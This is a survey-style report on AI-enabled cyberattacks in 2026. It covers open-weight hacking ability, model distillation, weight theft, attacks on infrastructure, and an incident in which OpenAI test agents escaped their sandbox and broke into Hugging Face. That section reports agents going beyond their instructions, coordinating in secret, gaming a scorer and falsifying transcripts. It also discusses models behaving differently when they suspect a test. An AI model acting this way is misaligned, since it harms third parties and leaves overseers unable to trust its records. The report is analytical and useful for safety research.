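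Other features of the tests make the models look weaker than they might be in an attack. Mythos Preview was still making progress in The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The planning agents in one ARTEX intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. The two counts may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that a spy service would not stop at the test's limit. A real operator can also give the agents stolen keys, suggest a different route, or choose an easier victim.

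Vapor Panda got into foreign ministries mainly with DeepSeek, whose models have scored well below the leaders in these tests. Many real networks are evidently easier to break into than the newest ranges. More realistic tests would help show how much easier, but they also carry a risk. In July 2026, agents with internet access in an AISI evaluation took action against real people and organisations.

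### Open release

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once it is public. How long a restriction on closed models can work therefore depends largely on how soon the best open-weight models reach the same level of hacking ability.

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, four days before the planned release of its weights. K3's single success in The Last Ones showed that it could take over a small, weakly defended network. It was much worse at writing exploits. CAISI (2026) tested this with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Models are scored in stages, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. K3 never reached the last stage, while the best American models reached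 it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76%. The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure this.

AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on single-skill tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

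Open-weight models are also cheaper. An attempt at The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others, but for the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, perhaps each against a different company.

In October, Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the weights, the company measured how well the model could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), an unusual step for an open-weight developer. Removing cyberattack material from the training cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%, so Moonshot raised the score by 57.5 points in about three months and then gave up 9.5 of them, about a sixth of the gain.

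Removing the material was better than doing nothing, but a model that scores 81% is still good at hacking. The lost ability may be easy to restore. K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base as K3 and differ mainly in its later training, so Moonshot had shown how much hacking ability such training can add. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further on exploits, and would need to recover less than ten points.

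AISI's tests confirmed that K3.1 Pro was still capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges. One of them, Doing Life, is a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled. K3.1 Pro took it over in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one run doesn't show that either model is better. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

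K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful run cost about $42 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an attacker an 83% chance of at least one success. Against a real company, though, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and make the next four harder.

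### Copying a model through its answers

A developer without access to a competitor's weights can still train its own model on the answers of the competitor's model, which AI researchers call distillation. For example, a company that wants a better hacking agent could give a leading model 10,000 practice exercises, record every command and explanation, and train its own model to reproduce only the successful attempts. The company still needs a capable model to start from, but it avoids much of the trial and error that the leading model needed to learn.

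Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it secretly to a competitor's model. One campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 850 a day for each account, which is one every 100 seconds. A legitimate programming agent can be that busy, so the developer may have to recognise a pattern across thousands of accounts. Anthropic had a similar problem with the Claude Code campaign.

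The US government issued an advisory on 8 September 2026 about such copying. Two days later, in a report on misuse, Anthropic accused Chinese firms of copying Claude. A developer can tell from its logs that someone collected answers, but not what the collector did with them. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses. A denial is just as hard to check, since AI companies rarely let outsiders inspect their training data.

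In July, the US government's science adviser said that Moonshot had copied from Anthropic, and The Decoder suggested that this could explain why its K3 model was so much worse at exploits than the American models. This is plausible because safeguards block many requests for exploits, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few exploits. A model trained on those answers would learn general programming better than hacking.

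But K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% three months later, so weak exploit writing did not hold Moonshot back for long. Maier reports that the company had greatly increased its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts at tasks. This method suits hacking because a computer can check whether an exploit works. Moonshot may also have found examples elsewhere. Either way, blocking the collection of answers would probably slow a well-funded developer but not stop it from building a strong hacking model.

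A company can make its model more expensive to copy by demanding proof of identity, hiding the model's reasoning, or limiting each account's queries. These measures also make the model less useful to honest customers, such as a small security firm that wants to test its clients' networks.

### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives the thief the model itself, while copying produces only an imitation. A state with the weights of Mythos could train away its refusals and use it without leaving any logs at Anthropic. The state would need expensive computers to run the model, but large states have those.

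The weights are a very large file, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. Anthropic has not published the size of Mythos, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. An intruder sending out one gigabit per second would need a little over six hours to steal a file of that size. If the company limited outgoing traffic from those machines to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 26 days, giving defenders much more time to notice it. The limit would not stop an employee who can carry a disk out of the building.

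RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for model weights in 2024, according to the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking services |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

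RAND thought that no AI company could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. That level is the relevant one for Mythos and its competitors, because a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system would surely be a top-priority target.

The companies have promised less in their published safety frameworks. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security at roughly RAND's second level for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework required the company to stop developing a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards and security.

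Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, so the company must have either decided that it had met this condition or changed the condition. Outsiders can test the safeguards by using the model, but they cannot easily test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal it.

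One court case shows how an employee could steal AI secrets. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for the benefit of China. Ding had used the access his job gave him to copy confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI, though he did not copy the weights of a model.

State-backed hackers also have the skills to steal the model itself. Storm-0940 reached its victims through a backup company that they trusted, and AI developers also depend on suppliers. Glasswing's partners use Mythos remotely, so a spy who broke into one could use the model for a while but would not find its weights there. However, Anthropic offers the model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so more than one company presumably has to guard the weights.

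### How long a restriction lasts

The two best measurements of the head start come from Mythos. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just under seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. The gap was about five months if measured from Mythos 5, which K3.1 Pro matched. Both figures fit AISI's estimate of four to seven months. AISI had warned in July that open-weight developers might take longer to reproduce the spring's sudden jump in ability, but in December it found that the gap had broadly held.

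If it continues to hold, an open-weight model should be able to solve Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September gives a date between January and early April, and counting from GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November gives one between mid-March and mid-June. The estimate would be too early if China's government stopped its companies from releasing their strongest models, or if more of those companies removed hacking ability and did so more thoroughly than Moonshot. Stolen weights could give one state the same ability overnight, possibly without anyone else knowing.

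Some attackers buy access to closed models instead of waiting for an open release. Martin reported that the NCSC in November attributed the lower cost of AI attacks partly to "illegal API resellers". However, a model accessed this way still has its safeguards.

Even six months is a short time for defenders. If a software maker needs one month to find a flaw with Mythos and two to write and test a patch, its customers have three months to install the patch. That is plenty for a company with automatic updates, but perhaps not for a hospital that can interrupt its systems only twice a year.

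The main argument for restriction is that those months can still prevent a lot of damage. If a software maker fixes a flaw in that time, later attackers cannot use it on updated machines. The AI developer can also use the time to improve its safeguards. The delay was especially valuable in spring 2026, when Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and browser and most of the flaws had no patch.

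Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one argument from sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is good evidence that Anthropic's lead was short and that one company can achieve little by holding back alone. It is weaker evidence that the ability was harmless, because AISI's tests found that both models were far ahead of their predecessors, and GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards that limited what attackers could do with it.

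A more serious objection is that restriction protects some people better than others. The first partners were mostly large American companies, which already had good security teams. Their fixes to Linux or Chrome help everyone who uses them, but nobody with Mythos was looking for flaws in the old custom software of a small town's water company. Israel's top cyberdefence official was still asking for access to such models in May. Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly exploring their use for attack, so a foreign government could reasonably see the restriction as a way for the United States to keep a weapon to itself.

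Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, which they can run without sending their data to anyone. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to fight off the attack. A ban on such models would have removed that defence too.

The best compromise is probably to restrict the strongest models for a few months while giving access to many more defenders, including small ones and those in allied countries. Anthropic's three tiers partly do this. But other governments learned from the American order in June that they could lose access to a model within days, which gave them a reason not to rely on such arrangements. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a reserve. If many governments follow this advice, they will want those models to be as strong as possible,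 and it will be harder to persuade anyone to withhold one.

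## The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In the attacks described so far, people chose the targets, though some, like the operators of exploit_agent, chose only the kind of website. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves, to look for something that would help them cheat in a test.

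The public has better evidence about this incident than about any of the state campaigns. OpenAI had records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and Hugging Face had records of the break-in. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts.

### A test with impossible tasks

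The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a particular vulnerability. The agent has to write an exploit that uses this vulnerability to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out how well its models could hack. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in a technical report on the incident that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Of the tasks the agents discussed,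 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face through previously unknown software flaws and login details left exposed online. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control of a group of connected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models. The Decoder reports that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

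Roughly 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. An expert who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the agents showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in cyber operations. No person took part in the break-in, so it was an unattended operation four months before Google disclosed exploit_agent. Unlike the operators of exploit_agent, who wanted to attack websites, OpenAI wanted a test score.

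### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents in an earlier run of the test gained administrator rights over the internal software service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; the staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service; OpenAI found the intrusion and took the service offline |
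| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents reached the internet again, through another flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Hugging Face detected the attack through an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

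They locked the agents out on 13 July, but by then the attack had lost most of its strength. Early on 12 July many agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, apparently without anyone having noticed the attack.

California says the attack lasted two and a half days, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says four and a half. The longer figure probably includes the preparations from 9 July.

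Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says its own alert of 19 July led staff to find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and that Hugging Face recognised the credentials when OpenAI contacted it. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

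### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about how safely it tested its models. It wants the court to make OpenAI stop the harm, give up any improper gains, and pay fines of $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A public interest law group filed an earlier suit, which Lotz (2026) covered in September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

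Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own timeline supports this. By 5 July the company knew that agents in this test had taken over an internal service, and it restarted its hacking tests two days later. It had blocked the flaws it knew about but had good reason to expect that such agents might find another. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

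The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It lists incidents at RubyGems, a library of shared code, at the German website DseWiki and at the Wikimedia Foundation, and says that agents took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems, and some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses. The total is hard to interpret without a list of incidents, because they could range from a visit to a forbidden website to another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI refused to provide such a list and answered its subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted documents.

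OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces. Other developers have disclosed that their agents escaped from tests, but this does not answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

### Why the agents went beyond their instructions

An AI agent can attack the wrong target because a hostile user tells it to, because someone specified its task badly, or because it goes beyond its instructions in order to finish the task.

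This incident involved no hostile user, unlike the Claude Code campaign, whose operators deceived the model into attacking their targets. OpenAI's staff had given the agents an ordinary test, and no published account suggests that anyone steered them towards Hugging Face.

The task was badly designed because it was impossible to complete honestly, which explains why so many agents looked for a way round it. But the instructions clearly limited each agent to one vulnerability in one program and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had mistakenly concluded that Hugging Face was part of the test, and many that had written in their reasoning that it was not. Before deciding to continue, one wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

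The evidence therefore best supports the third explanation, with the impossible tasks as a contributing cause. A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a human.

OpenAI blames reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. In one training task, for example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received full credit, which made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

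OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way, so they tried to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked commands or results, apparently all small trials. Falsifying transcripts is more troubling than copying an answer, because the people who run an agent depend on its records to find out what it did.

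The investigators found little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people, not just the scorer, but they are cautious about this because they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They also did not study whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

After the incident, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. This suggests that the danger depends a great deal on how an operator sets up an agent, so the finding is less reassuring about operators who deliberately remove such restraints.

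### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic has measured similar behaviour in its own models by placing them in a deliberately weakened test environment and counting how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

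The newer model stayed within bounds far more often in this test, but it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in one of its tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation.

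Suppose a model suspects a test in 92% of scenarios and never breaks out in those, but breaks out in 39% of the other 8%. Its overall score would be 3.1%, the same as that of Mythos 5.2, even though its behaviour outside tests had not improved. The assumption that a model never breaks out when it suspects a test is extreme, because a model that mentions a possible test may still act as it would anywhere else. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in Anthropic's test while apparently voicing such suspicions less often, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

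Even a true rate of 3.1% could be too high for an operator with thousands of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of them. The first agents to misbehave shared their tools with the others, and over 90% of the agents active on the message board as the attack grew joined in. Testing agents one at a time would not show how misbehaviour spreads between them.

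### If a state loses control of its agent

OpenAI predicts that attackers will develop groups of agents like these and use them deliberately. A state that did so would face the same problem as OpenAI, and the problem would be worse in some ways.

OpenAI rewarded unauthorised break-ins by accident, but a military or intelligence service would train its agent to break in and would want it to keep trying when the obvious route failed. Suppose such a service orders an agent to disable an air defence network. The agent cannot get in, but it works out that a telephone company in a neutral country maintains some of the network's equipment. Like the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, it might break into the telephone company first, although nobody had approved that.

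The spy agency might also be slower than OpenAI to notice. OpenAI's agents worked on the company's own computers, which recorded nearly everything they did, and OpenAI still took a week to recognise that its agents were behind the attack. A spy agency's AI agent may work inside a rival's network and send back as little as possible to avoid detection. The victim also can't call the agency to share findings, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did with each other.

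An agent could also keep running after its operators lose control of it. One that was already inside an Iranian network when Iran shut down its internet in February 2026 might not have received an order to stop, even one prompted by a ceasefire. Most agents would fail when cut off like this, because they depend on a model that runs elsewhere and few captured machines could run one. But more machines will be able to if capable models get smaller. Software can also spread out of control without AI, as the Russian malware NotPetya did in 2017.

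Keys and code that an agent leaves in a system can still be used after the agent stops running. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found some that earlier agents had left in an internal system and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI could clean up because it owned the system. A state would find it much harder to remove them from a foreign network, where someone else might find them first.

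The main reply is that operators can limit an agent's targets, tools and running time. They can run it from their own servers, allow it to connect only to approved addresses, and give it keys that expire after a day. These limits work best if they don't depend on the agent's obedience. OpenAI had also tried to keep its agents off the internet, but they got out by exploiting flaws in a service OpenAI had connected to their environment. The company now wants several independent barriers, so that a single flaw doesn't let an agent out.

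Such limits would prevent many accidents, but they also make an agent less useful for espionage. Frequent contact with its operators could expose the agent, and one that expires after a day cannot spy on a ministry for a year. An intelligence service that fears falling behind its rivals may therefore loosen the limits.

No state is publicly known to have lost control of an offensive AI agent. That is some comfort, but the public might well not hear about such a case. OpenAI disclosed the figure of more than 80 losses of control only to the attorney general's office, after the office subpoenaed it. An intelligence agency would have much stronger reasons for secrecy.

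## Attacks on food, water and communications: how large the damage could be

Most of the intrusions described so far ended in stolen data or money. In 2026 hackers also spoiled food in hundreds of shops and caused some American water systems to lose pressure, apparently without help from AI. AI agents have broken into companies that run essential services, but nobody has reported physical harm from those break-ins. The damage AI could add can therefore still only be estimated.

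### Freezers and blood banks

In October 2026, hackers used the internet to change the refrigeration settings at hundreds of French shops, and the food inside spoiled. France's finance minister said the attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (James, 2026, *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*). Parry (2026), in *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained*, gives a lower figure of 350 to 500 shops under investigation and mentions reports that some units overheated badly enough to contribute to fires.

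A second wave hit businesses in at least 11 European countries at the start of November. A Swedish supermarket said someone had set its units to 50°C, and a butcher in Athens found one set to 150°C. A shop freezer would not normally get near that temperature, but it stops cooling at such a setting. A technician took about two hours to regain control of the Athens unit, and the meat did not spoil.

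The same wave of attacks reached three sites of France's national blood service through a contractor that maintains its cold stores. The attackers changed the setting to 110°C on units that normally run at about -30°C. Alarms alerted the staff, who either regained control of the equipment or moved the stock elsewhere. The service reported no lost blood products and no harm to anyone's health (Martin, 2026, *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration*). It avoided losses like the supermarkets' because it had working alarms and somewhere else to put its stock.

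Axios reported on 6 November that there was no evidence of AI in the refrigeration attacks. The attackers could have used a model to find exposed controllers or write a program that changed hundreds of settings, without leaving any trace of it in the freezers. But they hardly needed one, since the Danish manufacturer Danfoss said that many of its affected units ran outdated software or were too old to receive updates. Nobody has identified the attackers, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it might never be possible to do so.

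Freezers had also failed in late August at at least six commissaries, the grocery shops on American military bases. At Fort Huachuca in Arizona, the freezers switched to defrosting overnight and heated the food. The Pentagon is treating the failures as a suspected hack (Satter, Vicens and Stewart, 2026, *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say*), and officials suspect hackers linked to Iran (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers*). The government has not published evidence of a link to Iran or confirmed that the failures were deliberate. Such a doubtful attribution could be dangerous in a crisis. On 5 November US agencies warned that hackers were targeting temperature controls worldwide (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US agencies warn of refrigeration hacks amid suspected attacks on military bases*).

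### Water systems

The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 were more serious. The hackers attacked programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. They targeted more than 100 water systems in July alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said the attackers changed passwords to lock out operators and disconnected controllers from the network. Some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand for a long time.

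Victims also told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI warned that low pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits the plants' staff, who quickly isolated the affected systems.

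Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, but CISA did not name a culprit. TechRadar's account does not mention AI, and changing a password on an exposed controller does not require AI.

The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so 100 targets are roughly one in every 1,500 systems. The number of targets could rise quickly, though. The FBI noted that contractors often set up the networks of several utilities in similar ways, which lets an attacker repeat a successful method. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota.

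### Infrastructure companies that AI agents entered

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in late November 2026, and four of them succeeded. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and the agents got into two of these operators without causing major disruption. The figures come from Florian Schütz, head of the Swiss cybersecurity agency, as reported in The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The attackers are unknown, and the agency did not name the victims or explain which of their systems the agents reached. An intrusion at an electricity supplier, for example, might have got no further than its billing department. Some of the victims came forward voluntarily, so other attacks may well have gone unreported.

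Microsoft gave much more detail about a break-in at an unnamed internet provider, which The Hacker News covered in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, the intruder was searching subscriber records that contained names, addresses and telephone numbers. The intruder also planted web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. When a login or connection failed, the intruder repeatedly switched to another account, tool or route.

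The compromised machines communicated with a server that hosted a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, a free testing framework similar to ARTEX. Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI divided the work. The intruder also tested a program for communicating with network management systems, which may mean they were interested in the equipment that carries customers' traffic. There is no report that anyone lost their connection.

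On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI frameworks since at least October to attack governments, police forces and critical infrastructure worldwide. The bureau did not name victims or say how many incidents there were, and it said people still directed the tools. CISA had reported "numerous incidents" in the United States, but The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that the agency did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. These warnings are good evidence that the tools are widely used, but they give little information about damage.

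| Attack | Evidence of AI | What the attackers reached | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European refrigeration, October and November 2026 | None found | Temperature controls in shops and at three blood service sites | Spoiled food and reported fires; no blood products lost |
| Freezers at US bases, August 2026 | None known | Possibly the freezers' controls | Spoiled food |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | None known | Controllers for pumps and valves | Lost pressure, flooding |
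| Swiss organisations, November 2026 | The Swiss agency confirmed the use of AI agents | Systems at four organisations, including two infrastructure operators | No major disruption |
| Internet provider, disclosed December 2026 | A CyberStrikeAI panel on the attacker's server | Subscriber records and three more servers | None reported |
| Attacks in the FBI's December warning | The FBI reported AI frameworks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

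### From the office network to the machinery

An intruder with administrator rights over a power company's whole office network can read the managers' emails and lock every file in the accounts department, but the turbines keep running because a separate network controls them. If the networks are well designed, only a few closely guarded connections link the two.

An intruder who gets across then has to deal with unfamiliar equipment. A power station may contain controllers from several manufacturers, some of them decades old, and many use different software and protocols from office computers. The intruder also has to know the particular site. A controller may show that valve 14 is open, but not whether closing it would stop the station or only turn off the water in a washroom. That information may be in an engineering drawing, or only an operator may know it.

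Safety systems are a further barrier. They monitor quantities such as pressure and speed, and shut a machine down before it destroys itself. Many work independently of the main controls, and some are purely mechanical. They make it much harder to wreck a turbine, which could take months to replace, but they do less to prevent a blackout, since an emergency shutdown also stops the electricity.

Staff can often take over by hand as well. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power within hours by switching the equipment back on by hand.

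The attackers of 2026 met few of these barriers. Many of the water controllers were accessible from the internet, so the attackers didn't have to cross an office network to reach them. Tampering with a freezer also requires almost no knowledge of the site, because its temperature setting is easy to understand.

### Which barriers AI lowers

AI probably helps attackers most by supplying knowledge. A model can translate and explain an old controller's manual and interpret the controller's program. It can also search thousands of stolen documents for the drawing that shows what a particular valve does. A saboteur could use a model to study a factory much as the Russian group studied the drone software it had stolen. This work used to require specialists, and few groups had enough of them to prepare attacks on dozens of sites at once.

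AI can probably also help an intruder attack the controls themselves, as a newer Mythos Preview did in AISI's Cooling Tower simulation. But a real plant may have night-shift staff who notice a strange reading and take over by hand.

AI helps much less against physical barriers. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of the computer commands sent to the pumps. Attacks on physical sites are also hard to practise, because few attackers can buy a copy of a power station, whereas the Changsha group could test its exploits on copies of a network device. An AI agent that invents results might also misunderstand the site and shut down the wrong machine, which would alert the staff before the agent had done much damage.

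For now, AI is therefore more likely to increase the number of attacks on small, simple sites than to make it easy to destroy a large power station. A group that can attack 100 water systems by hand might manage several thousand with AI agents, if enough systems are exposed.

### NotPetya as a benchmark

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence carried out a single attack, without AI, that did about $10 billion in total damage by the White House's estimate. Its hackers broke into the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program and used the program's updates to distribute NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. Victims who paid could not recover their files. The malware spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. Within hours it had reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the Danish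 shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck.

NotPetya followed fixed instructions, so it stopped wherever its few methods did not work. A team of AI agents could try another way in, as the intruder at the internet provider did. Italy's national cyber response team said in November 2026 that it had seen agents break into many systems within a few hours. But agents depend on access to a model, whereas NotPetya's copies cost its makers nothing and needed no remote server. AI might help most in preparing such an attack, by finding a supplier to compromise and building malware with more ways to spread.

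### Multiplying attackers by losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they multiply four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per successful attack

The following example uses invented numbers for ransomware attacks on medium-sized companies.

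| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 40 | × 2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Loss per successful attack | $5 million | $6 million | × 1.2 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $432 million | × 4.3 |

The expected loss more than quadruples, even though none of the four numbers more than doubles. A study that measured only one of them, such as a model's success rate in a hacking test, would miss most of the increase.

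AI could also lower the total expected loss. Suppose the 50 attackers use AI to make 60 attempts each instead of 20, but target small shops, where a successful attack costs the victim only $1 million. At the same 2% success rate, the number of victims rises from 20 to 60, while the expected loss falls from $100 million to $60 million.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of their nine scenarios. All four factors contributed to the increases, in different proportions. Neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI. The estimates were much higher for an AI system that could reliably complete every task in two hacking benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so these higher estimates are probably closer to the current risk.

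The inputs are mostly judgements. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and the researchers extended the method to the others by using language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts often predicted much smaller increases than the human experts did in quantities such as the number of attackers, so the results may be too low if the human experts were right. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

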